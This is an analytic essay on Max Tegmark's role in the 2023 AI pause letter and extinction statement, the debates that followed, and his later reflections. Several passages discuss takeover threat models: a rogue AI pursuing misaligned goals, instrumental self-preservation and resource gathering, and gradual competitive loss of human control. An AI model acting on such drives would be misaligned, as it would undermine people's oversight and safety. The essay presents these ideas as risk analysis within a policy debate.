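# Max Tegmark and the 2023 Statement on AI Extinction Risk

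## The pause letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, released the pause letter, an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, released the extinction statement, a single public sentence that places the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, signed both, but his institute, FLI, wrote only the pause letter.

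*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023), addressed to US senators that October, identifies him as a professor of physics at MIT and as president and co-founder of FLI. The institute dates from 2014. Fortune (2023) named Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype, as its co-founders, and described it as one of the most vocal groups calling for more regulation of AI. When CAIS gathered names for its one-sentence statement in May, Tegmark already led an organisation that had publicly made a much more specific demand.

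### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about 600 words long. Its central demand is that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. FLI's page for the letter is dated 22 March 2023. Fortune covered it on 29 March, when more than 1,100 people had signed.

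FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, it wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." A voluntary pause fails if one serious competitor keeps training, so companies' promises to pause if their rivals did would not have been enough. The proposal therefore depended heavily on government intervention.

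During the six months, labs and outside experts were to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also asked governments for measures including new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The pause was narrower than its critics sometimes assumed. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

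FLI gave its reasons for a pause mostly as questions. It asked whether to let machines fill people's information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, and whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter does not contain the word "extinction". FLI also quoted OpenAI to support its case. In a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, OpenAI had written that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point". FLI replied, "That point is now."

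By August 2026 the pause letter had 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk's made headlines, and the Future of Life Institute used its newsletter to advertise those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter was aimed at AI labs, but Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few signatures came from the leading ones.

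### The extinction statement

Two months later, CAIS published a 22-word statement. In it, CAIS wrote that lowering the chance that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as its examples.

In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave two reasons for publishing the statement. People were already discussing many risks from AI, but CAIS thought that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. It also wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

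Something is common knowledge, in the technical sense, when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose most researchers at a lab are privately worried, but each believes the others are not. Each stays quiet to avoid looking odd, and they all take the silence as confirmation that the others are not worried. A public list of names can correct this mistake, but a private survey would not unless the results got out. Hendrycks described more or less this situation to Roose, saying that people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many would express concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

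The statement was deliberately short. Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about which dangers mattered most or what to do about them, and he thought a list of thirty interventions would dilute the message. He told Fortune that with a longer text, "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The statement proposed no policies, but he said he hoped it would inspire more thought about which ones could reduce the risk.

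The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network researcher who had just left Google. It then reached the major labs, where some employees signed. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact. CAIS later used an online form that asked for a work email address, a title and an affiliation, and warned of a delay before new names appeared.

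More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. They included:

- the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman
- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook
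- professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology
- public figures such as the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben

In its newsletter a week later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said the signatories came from more than two dozen countries. Meta's leaders were conspicuously absent, as CAIS pointed out in its press release, and Yann LeCun, who ran the company's AI research, had not signed either. By 2024, however, the list included one research scientist from Meta AI, Felix Juefei Xu.

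### What the sentence commits a signer to

The extinction statement commits its signers to fairly little if read literally. A signer accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that people can lower the chance, and that the world should treat doing so as a priority. The statement proposes no policy and gives no date or probability. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 50 could both sign honestly. It also specifies no mechanism, so it suits people who fear deliberate misuse as well as people who fear systems that escape human control.

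The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about priority, though it is easy to read more into it. A problem's priority depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much good extra effort would do, so a signer could think nuclear war much more likely than extinction from AI and still want the world to work on both. CAIS made the comparison easier to misread with its press release headline, which was not part of the statement people signed. The headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds more like a claim about the size of the danger.

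"Extinction" is also narrower than "existential", the word reporters often used. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk includes this, as well as futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Roose described the signatories as warning of an "existential threat", which is true of many of them but goes beyond the statement's text.

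### Why some people signed only one

FLI's letter, about 600 words long, demanded a pause with a threshold (GPT-4), a duration and a fallback, but never mentioned extinction. CAIS warned of extinction in a 22-word statement that made no specific demand. This difference largely explains who signed which document.

Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Altman gave his reasons at an MIT event in April, where he said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". *'Lacked technical nuance'* (Dixit, 2023) reports that he also denied an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5. According to Fox News, he agreed with parts of the letter's argument and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it. However, he did not think the letter was "the optimal way to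 address it".

Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter came out, and Meyer attributed his absence from the signatories to a reluctance to criticise any company while Google employed him. That can't fully explain his absence, because Hinton continued to reject a pause after he left. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) recounts that in early May he told Reuters a pause was "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't". He proposed continuing to develop AI for its benefits while putting "comparable resources" into making it safe. In the same week, he called the danger existential and close enough to need hard work immediately.

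Hassabis's objection went further. In an interview in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he said that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help" because the whole world would have to join, including China, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a pause might make things worse, and gave the example of a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips and data centres kept improving. By the end, many more people would have enough computing power to build dangerous systems, and the race would resume among many unknown competitors instead of a few companies whose leaders know each other. This seems a good argument against a long pause on AI alone, but it is much weaker against FLI's proposal, because hardware does not change that much in six months and FLI also wanted governments to track large pools of computing power.

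These objections are all about the remedy rather than the danger, and CAIS had left the remedy out of its statement. Even so, Hassabis told Mallaby that he thought long and hard before signing and would have liked a sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk at all.

Musk and Wozniak, the pause letter's most famous signatories, were both missing from the extinction statement when it came out. A smaller group signed both. Besides Tegmark and Bengio, it included Tallinn, FLI's executive director Anthony Aguirre, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, all of whom appear in the early *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) and on the CAIS list.

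Critics objected that the statement proposed no remedy. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail was a big draw for Altman and Anthropic's leaders, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. The linguist Emily Bender, whose research FLI had cited in the pause letter, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, bias and energy use. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies would keep improving a technology they feared so gravely, and suggested that it might be time to put the brakes on.

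Meyer's explanation is only an inference about the executives' motives. It may well fit some of them, but it does not fit the list as a whole, which includes many philosophers, physicists and computer scientists with no AI company to promote. On the charge of distraction, CAIS had acknowledged present harms in its press release. In its newsletter, it also backed legal liability for AI developers, an idea it credited to the AI Now Institute, which works on those harms. Goudarzi's question is harder to answer. If the fear is real, some kind of restraint ought to follow, but the statement leaves that open. FLI had already called for a pause in its March letter.

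### Tegmark's signature

Tegmark was listed as a signatory of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from the start, or within a day of it. A copy saved on 31 May 2023 lists him under "AI Scientists", between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the security expert Bruce Schneier. His name is still on the longer list from 2024. Because it comes well down the page, copies that reproduce only the top of the list omit it.

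Tegmark signed the pause letter as an MIT professor and as president of FLI. On the extinction statement he is listed only as "Professor, MIT, Center for AI and Fundamental Interactions", while Aguirre is listed under FLI's name. This is weak evidence, but it fits the division of labour between the two organisations. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), published the same day as the statement with a list of policies, the institute wrote that it "did not develop this statement" but strongly supported it.

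Tegmark does not seem to have issued a personal comment on signing. CAIS quoted only one signatory, Hendrycks, in its press release, and FLI's response carries the byline "The FLI Team". Tegmark did talk about the danger in public that week. The Indonesian news site VIVA reported an interview with the Swedish broadcaster SVT in which he warned that people could lose control of their society to superintelligence, meaning machines much smarter than themselves.

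## Tegmark's case for the statement in May and June 2023

On 30 May, Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a list of policies it wanted. The list does not carry his name, so he might have worded it differently. He made his own case in two interviews over the next three weeks, the first on 1 June on the American news programme Democracy Now! and the second just before a public debate in Toronto.

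### The policies FLI attached to the statement

FLI recommended:

- international agreements to limit the spread of high-risk AI, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention
- intergovernmental organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to promote peaceful uses of AI and enforce safeguards
- audits of a developer's safety and security procedures before any large training run, like the containment rules for dangerous biological research
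- government approval before a developer deploys a system above a set level of capability, and monitoring afterwards, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines
- a ban on openly publishing the most powerful systems unless they meet strict safety and ethics requirements
- a pause on developing systems that "significantly exceed the current state-of-the-art"

The new recommendation dropped the GPT-4 threshold and the six-month minimum from the pause proposed in March. Read literally, it would have allowed a model slightly better than GPT-4, but the pause could have lasted much longer. FLI quoted its original demand further down the page, so the change may just be loose wording.

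The extinction statement mentions none of these policies. FLI based them on the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. It reasoned that if AI belongs with those dangers, governments should handle it the same way, with treaties, inspectors, licences and containment rules. FLI thought these had worked without stifling science or industry. It also argued that rivalry between great powers need not prevent agreement, since governments agreed the nuclear treaty during the Cold War and the biological one came into force only five years later.

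This moves from comparing priorities to comparing remedies, and a signer could accept the first comparison without the second, as Hinton did. In a clip that opened Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, he likened the threat to nuclear weapons and hoped the United States, China, Europe and Japan would cooperate against it, but said that "stopping development is infeasible".

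The precedents show that rivals can sign such treaties, but they're much weaker evidence that an AI treaty would hold. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make more. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. FLI's proposal for audits before large training runs seems the best fit, because those runs need large data centres, which are easier to find than software.

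FLI ended by complaining that the two months since its letter had brought White House discussions, Senate hearings and now an open admission of the danger by the leaders of the main AI companies, but "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". It wrote that the companies were, if anything, going faster.

Tegmark himself supported at least one item on the list. He told Democracy Now! that companies can't start selling a new medicine in supermarkets without first convincing government experts that it is safe, and that high-risk AI should face a similar requirement. In September he repeated this by email for TIME's *Max Tegmark*, calling an AI version of the FDA "our best course of action".

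### Two letters, one conversation

On Democracy Now! Tegmark discussed the pause letter and the extinction statement together, as "these open letters". He said their purpose was to "mainstream this conversation" about losing control of AI and going extinct, whereas people used to make fun of anyone who raised the idea. This is close to CAIS's stated aim. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the CAIS preamble expressed the hope that the statement would "open up discussion". Tegmark's description fits the pause letter less well, since FLI had asked the labs for a pause.

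Three weeks later, Tegmark discussed both texts in an interview published by the Canadian outlet The Hub. Its executive director, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded the interview before the Toronto debate and asked which of the other side's arguments Tegmark gave the most credence to. Tegmark didn't really pick one, but said that his pessimism came largely from how flippant society and many researchers had been about the risk, and that this was changing. First, famous researchers had called for a pause. Then, "even more recently", a who's who of AI, including Hassabis and Altman as well as academics, had signed a statement that the technology could cause extinction. He found this "extremely encouraging".

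Tegmark described a race between the power of AI and the wisdom with which people manage it. The power had grown faster than he expected, and the wisdom more slowly. In his view, a pause would give the wisdom time to catch up. The statement made him more hopeful because people who build AI systems now agreed in public that the danger was real, which he saw as a sign that the wisdom was growing.

In that answer he did not mention that Hassabis and Altman had not supported the pause, though he certainly knew it. That April he had pointed out in an essay for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), that neither man had agreed to one. The two texts are successive steps towards getting people to talk about extinction, but they are harder to see as successive steps towards a pause, because the second won over the company leaders by not asking for one.

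### The warnings from physics and biology

Tegmark's first argument on Democracy Now! was that leading scientists had only twice before warned about the very thing they were making. Physicists did so in the 1940s about nuclear Armageddon, and biologists in the early 1970s about cloning people and editing the DNA of babies. In his view, biology was the success story, because the world decided not to do those things and the biotech industry flourished anyway. He concluded that AI researchers should follow the biologists, and that companies should have to prove their most powerful products are safe before release.

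Tegmark was loose with the history. Biologists' best-known warning of the 1970s was about splicing genes into bacteria. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments, and most did until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year. That would have been a better precedent for Tegmark, because it was an actual pause. The ban on editing babies has also failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a court later jailed him.

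Even with the history corrected, the argument supports only part of what Tegmark wanted it to support. Warnings from people who know a technology well and have reasons to promote it are good evidence that the danger deserves attention, but little evidence of how likely extinction is. The physicists' warning also did not stop governments from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, so there is one success and one partial failure to learn from.

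LeCun, who argued against Tegmark in Toronto, used history to reach the opposite conclusion. He told The Hub that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. Asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had invented it was, he argued, like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He said engineers would build AI gradually and test it in a closed environment, and if they couldn't make it safe, they wouldn't build it. He cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people took seriously in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous.

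LeCun accepted that powerful technology can be dangerous, but he disputed Tegmark's view that companies need outside force to hold back. His examples don't support him much. Regulators certify aircraft engines before they may carry passengers. The nuclear rocket he mentioned, Project Orion, was a planned spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and the project ended soon after a 1963 treaty banned such explosions in the atmosphere and in space. LeCun also said there was no incentive to build dangerous machines because people would not want them. This argument works when the danger falls on the buyer, as with an unreliable engine, but customers may be quite happy with a product that puts everyone else at risk.

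Tegmark replied to industry promises by saying that drug companies had made them too. He said the scandals of the 1950s led policymakers to create the FDA. The agency is older than that, and Congress first required proof of safety before sale in 1938, after a medicine killed about a hundred people. His dates are wrong, but he is right that companies asked for trust, people died, and the law then changed. The best reason to want approval rules for AI in place beforehand is that an extinction would leave nobody to change the law afterwards.

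### Extinction as a side effect

Tegmark said that he didn't want "extinction" to sound like hyperbole, so he explained how it might happen. His argument on Democracy Now! runs roughly as follows:

1. People have driven other species extinct, usually without hating them. They cut down rainforests because they wanted the resources.
2. Those species could not stop them, because people were more intelligent.
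3. AI may become more intelligent than people and have goals that don't match theirs.
4. People could then die out in the same way, as a side effect.

Tegmark overstated the evidence for his first premise when he said that humans had already wiped out roughly half of the species alive a few thousand years ago. The documented share is far lower. In his April essay he had written that people had killed off 83 per cent of wild mammals, but that figure is the decline in their total mass, not in the number of species. The argument holds without either figure, because a single case, such as the West African black rhino, is enough to show that this kind of extinction happens.

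In the essay he also said more about why an AI would do harm that nobody asked for. Almost any open-ended goal would lead a system to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help with the goal. It might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, though he thought it much more likely that people would be unable to predict what killed them.

LeCun objected that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate. He argued that humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and chimpanzees did. Orangutans, he said, have no such desire, and the smartest people are not usually the ones who want to lead. He expected engineers to build machines that are "subservient to us".

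This partly misses Tegmark's point, because the loggers in his example wanted timber and had no wish to dominate the animals in the forest. Bengio, Tegmark's debate partner, made a similar argument. He said an agent has to survive long enough to achieve almost any goal, so self-preservation is useful even to a machine with no desire for power.

LeCun's objection does apply to the premise about mismatched goals. Rhinos had no say in what humans want, whereas people will design AI systems and can try to choose their goals. The disagreement is about whether they can do this reliably. LeCun thought he knew how, but admitted he hadn't built his solution, "so we don't know if it works". He agreed that systems like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which he doubted. Tegmark had conceded in April that the researchers working on the problem,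 himself included, had no trustworthy plan. Neither side had a working method, which seems a stronger argument for caution than the rhino analogy.

### A shared interest with China

Tegmark also hoped the statement would improve relations between China and the West. He told Democracy Now! that most policymakers had until then seen AI as a source of power, so everybody wanted it first. Once they understood that everybody could lose the race, he argued, their incentives would align, because Chinese leaders wanted to stay in charge of their country as much as Western leaders did. He said nobody would have to persuade China to take precautions, since it already restricted its AI companies more tightly than the United States did. In April he had called the contest a "suicide race" and mocked the objection "But China!".

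A government's own fear of extinction may not be enough to make it careful. Suppose a government would gain V by building superhuman AI first, would lose L if people lost control of it, and puts the chance of losing control at *p*. Racing looks worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*)V is greater than *p*L. A warning from leading scientists may raise the government's estimate of *p*, which makes racing look worse. But if the government expects its rival to race anyway, staying out removes only part of the danger. It must then weigh the extra risk from joining in, which may be small, against what it would lose by coming second.

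So two governments could share Tegmark's fear and still race, unless each could check that the other had stopped. FLI's proposed treaties and inspectors address this problem. If Tegmark is right about incentives, they would be easier to negotiate, but they would still be needed.

His evidence about China is also ambiguous. In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules requiring generative AI output to reflect "core socialist values". The rules support Tegmark's claim that the government was determined to keep control of its society, but it was mostly worried about what its own citizens might read.

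### Petty and the harms already happening

The sharpest exchange on Democracy Now! was with Tawana Petty, director of policy and advocacy at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against racism, sexism and other forms of oppression in AI. She said that women such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had been warning about existing harms for years. She mentioned discrimination in medicine, police use of face recognition on protesters, and false arrests after misidentification, including two prominent cases that began in Detroit. She said it would have been "really great" to have had the voices of the mostly white men in the tech industry back then.

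Tegmark answered that he strongly supported everything she had said but refused to choose between the risks. He compared choosing to stopping work on cancer prevention "because it distracts from stroke prevention". He said society had the resources to address both, and that infighting among people who wanted to rein in Big Tech would only help its lobbyists. He added that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

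Petty agreed that the two groups should work together, but said the people working on AI ethics had never been the ones refusing. Google had dismissed Gebru after she warned about large language models, and companies had closed their ethics departments. Bengio took Petty's earlier remarks as an accusation, called it false and listed his work on ethics and human rights. At the end of the programme, Petty said she had not meant to attack either man's work, and that people were "already dying from health discrimination with algorithms".

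She objected to whose warnings get heard and to what the new attention would displace. Her objection bears on the statement's claim that reducing the risk of extinction should be a *global priority*, but it doesn't contradict any of Tegmark's premises about extinction, since she never argued that AI could not kill everyone.

The cancer comparison is a good reply to the claim that nobody should work on extinction while present harms remain, but a poor one to Petty's complaint about the past. Hospitals treat strokes and cancer at once because both have long had funding and respect, and she was saying that her field had gone without. Tegmark's last remark also weakens his case for not choosing, because if extinction makes every other issue irrelevant, it seems that it should come first. A commenter on the forum LessWrong who had watched the exchange thought that both men had missed her point,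 and that she wanted action on present harms to be part of their demands from the start.

A regulator that can refuse approval to a dangerous system could also refuse one that discriminates. In its list, FLI wanted developers to show that a system posed no undue risk to "individuals, communities, or society". Bengio similarly said on the programme that the regulations needed in the short term would help with all the risks.

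### Three ways it could happen

Before the debate, Griffiths asked Tegmark what an existential catastrophe from AI might look like. He gave The Hub three answers.

The first was **rogue AI**, a system that relentlessly pursues a goal out of line with human goals. This is the rhino argument again.

The second was **malicious use**. Even an AI that always obeys its owner could do harm, because some owners would want it to. Tegmark mentioned mass shooters who try to kill as many people as possible, and imagined one with a superintelligent assistant. AI could also speed up dangerous research, such as the design of a biological weapon.

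The third was **competition**, which he thought was the most obvious but "remarkably little discussed". Companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them with better and cheaper machines. Then the same thing happens to chief executives, generals and governments. No machine has to rebel, and each decision to hand over control makes sense to whoever makes it. People end up without control or economic use, and Tegmark said it was "pretty obvious that that could end badly".

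That last step is the least certain. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe but not yet extinction, and machines that don't need people might still leave them alive. Tegmark called loss of control "the first step" towards extinction but didn't say what would follow it.

On malicious use, LeCun argued that people with good intentions will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. He noted that social media companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda. But defence isn't always as easy as attack. Removing a violent post after an hour still does some good, whereas a vaccine that arrives after an engineered pandemic has spread may be too late for most people.

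Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute and LeCun's partner in the debate, thought that malicious use was the only plausible danger of the three, and that it was not existential. Her main reason was that complex systems, though fragile, also protect themselves, and that the layers of society's institutions and technologies would protect it "against any sudden shock". She expected AI to spread disinformation, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but did not think any of this would come close to killing everyone.

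Resilience is a serious objection to the step from a large disaster to extinction. Killing everyone is a very different task from killing most people, and Tegmark said little in these interviews about how an attacker would do it. Resilience is a weaker objection to rogue AI, which could keep working against people's defences. It barely applies to competition, where there is no sudden shock and the institutions that should protect people are the ones handing over control.

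Mitchell gave a separate answer to the competition argument, saying she saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. She said current systems had no desires or agency of their own, and she criticised press reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. According to her, a human had typed every prompt and suggested hiring someone. This was a fair correction about one model in 2023, but companies have since built agents that work for long stretches without human input. If AI stays well below human ability, none of Tegmark's three routes is possible, so Mitchell's doubt about AI's progress was the most far-reaching objection anyone made to him that month. But it was a forecast, and LeCun, on her own side, expected human-level AI eventually.

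### The vote in Toronto

The Munk Debate took place on 22 June at Roy Thomson Hall, which Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) describes as sold out. Tegmark and Bengio argued for the resolution, "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

The wording left it unclear how much the two sides disagreed. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, a later LessWrong post, Tegmark said on stage that "the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". A one-in-a-million chance would fit both claims. Bengio told LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem meant admitting there was a problem. LeCun counted on engineers to fix it, while Tegmark wanted governments to make sure they did.

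Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gave an early figure for the result, which a commenter then replaced with the organisers' final tally:

| | For the resolution | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners, because under the debate's rules the side that gains votes wins. Nearly two-thirds of voters still sided with Tegmark and Bengio.

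The shift is too small to show much about who argued better. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt, who sympathised with Tegmark's side, noted that nobody knew how many people had replied. In a news item a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the net change. If one in ten people on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67 per cent to 63.6, almost exactly the actual result, because the larger side had more people to lose.

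## Tegmark's view of what the two texts achieved, 2023–2024

Six months after FLI published the pause letter, no company had paused, but Tegmark considered the letter a success. In late September 2023 he told the Guardian, MIT Technology Review and the news site Semafor that he had wanted people to talk openly about slowing down, and now they did. There was still no law that would make the companies slow down.

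### Making worry respectable

In Albergotti's Semafor interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023), Tegmark said people had a lot of "pent up anxiety" about AI but kept it to themselves for fear of looking like Luddites. His key goal was to "legitimize" the worry. He was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", and the size of the reaction overwhelmed him. He credited the letter with bringing about Senate hearings, making politicians suddenly comfortable asking questions, and leading people far outside AI to object to "tech bros" deciding the future.

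He told MIT Technology Review much the same, and added that the companies were still moving ahead at full speed while the United States had no meaningful regulation.

All of this, including Tegmark's verdict of success, was about the pause letter. He did not mention the extinction statement to Semafor, and in the Guardian article it was the reporter who introduced it, as something that had followed FLI's letter. He came closest to judging the two texts together in June, when he told The Hub that both had encouraged him.

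Tegmark may have redefined success after failing to get a pause, but he did not first offer this explanation in September. On 1 June he was already telling Democracy Now! that the aim was to bring the conversation into the mainstream. That aim still fits poorly with a letter that demanded a pause. People can shift the debate by making a demand they don't expect anyone to meet, but this is also a convenient thing to say about a demand that failed.

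Aguirre's goal also changed. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he was "pretty hopeful" that a coming British summit was the best bet for "slowing down" AI. Axios called this a subtle reframing of the six-month pause. Six months later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. But he wrote that companies had, if anything, sped up, and that the most powerful systems were "still largely ungoverned".

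By September Tegmark's idea of a pause had changed too. He wanted safety standards like those for medicines, and companies that could not yet meet them would have to wait, so the length of the pause would depend on the evidence rather than a set period. Albergotti asked whether testing a finished system might come too late. Tegmark replied that governments already regulate dangerous virus research in the laboratory, before any product exists. He also wanted sellers of AI chips to know who their big buyers were, since the data centres use so much power that one "can detect it from space".

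### The race to the bottom

Tegmark had a sympathetic explanation for why executives who had signed the extinction statement kept building AI. He told the Guardian that many company leaders privately wanted a pause, but that competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom" in which nobody can pause alone. He told MIT Technology Review that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were very concerned themselves. He argued that if one of them paused, rivals would overtake the company, and somebody who didn't want to pause would take over as chief executive. In his view, only governments could make everyone pause together.

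The race between companies is a prisoner's dilemma, much like the race between governments. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get a result that neither wanted. A rule that binds both would leave them better off by their own standards.

The argument explains how someone can sincerely fear a technology and keep building it. It also implies that a trapped executive should welcome a law that binds everyone as the only way out. The record is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. Aguirre accused Big Tech in general of "aggressively lobbying against regulation". An executive might want good rules and oppose bad ones, but an executive who wanted no rules would claim the same thing.

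The argument is less convincing for people who joined the race late. Musk signed the pause letter, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted reports that he was soon backing a rival to ChatGPT. He launched xAI that July. Tegmark told MIT Technology Review that Musk wanted a pause but felt he had to keep competing without one. But Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and nobody would have dismissed him for staying out. Shareholders also can't easily remove Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta.

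OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is better evidence for Tegmark's view. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. This gives some idea of the resistance a board would face if it tried to impose a pause, although the dispute wasn't about one.

I expect that Tegmark excuses executives mostly by describing their choice as pausing alone or carrying on.

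They could have said publicly what binding pause they would accept, or called off their lobbyists, and it is not obvious that they would have lost their jobs for doing either. Tegmark's claim about what they privately wanted also rests on conversations that nobody else can check, and Hassabis has argued publicly that a moratorium would not help.

Tegmark gave Semafor a less forgiving picture. In it, everybody is driving at full speed towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just past the edge, and thick fog hides where the edge is. Many of the drivers believe that when they get there they will have enough power to turn round and stop the others, so they are betting that they will win rather than driving because they are trapped.

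### Publicity, regulation and the "galaxy-brained" reply

Some critics suspected commercial motives behind the signatures. The Los Angeles Times reported on the day of the statement that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper compared this with Facebook's approach of asking for rules and then taking part when lawmakers write them. Its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), a critic named Lomas objected that the statement was used to lobby policymakers instead of to call for a pause, which might have hurt OpenAI's lead. An essayist in Undark expected efforts to "mitigate the risk of extinction" to produce vague white papers and workshops,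 which would cost far less than repairing the harm AI was already doing.

Tegmark answered in May 2024, in an interview with the Guardian's technology editor. *Big tech has distracted world from existential risk of AI* (Hern, 2024) quotes him calling the idea "pretty galaxy-brained", meaning too clever to be plausible. He said it would be "quite 4D chess" for Altman to try to avoid regulation by telling everybody that AI could kill them and then persuading people like Tegmark to sound the alarm.

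This is a good reply to the charge that executives invented the danger to escape regulation. FLI was founded before OpenAI, and CAIS, which is not a company, wrote the statement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also undercuts the claim that talk of extinction created the hype. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people worry.

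But the reply does not address the charge of regulatory capture, which is that companies want regulation that suits them. A large company can afford lawyers, audits and a long approval process that would put a small one out of business. The charge applies to Tegmark's own proposal for an AI version of the FDA, even if every executive signed in good faith. It isn't decisive, since approval rules for medicines also favour large companies and most people still want them.

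The charge that the warnings served as marketing doesn't require a plot either. An executive who sincerely warns that a product could end the world is also telling investors that it will be extremely powerful. Tegmark defended the executives' motives, but a warning can bring publicity whatever the motive.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Tegmark gave Hern that interview at the AI summit in Seoul. He was still "quite delighted" with how the pause letter had legitimised the conversation about AI risk, and mentioned that even the man at his gas station now worried about AI replacing people. But he was unhappy that attention had moved from extinction to a broader idea of safety, which he thought risked delaying strict rules for the most powerful systems.

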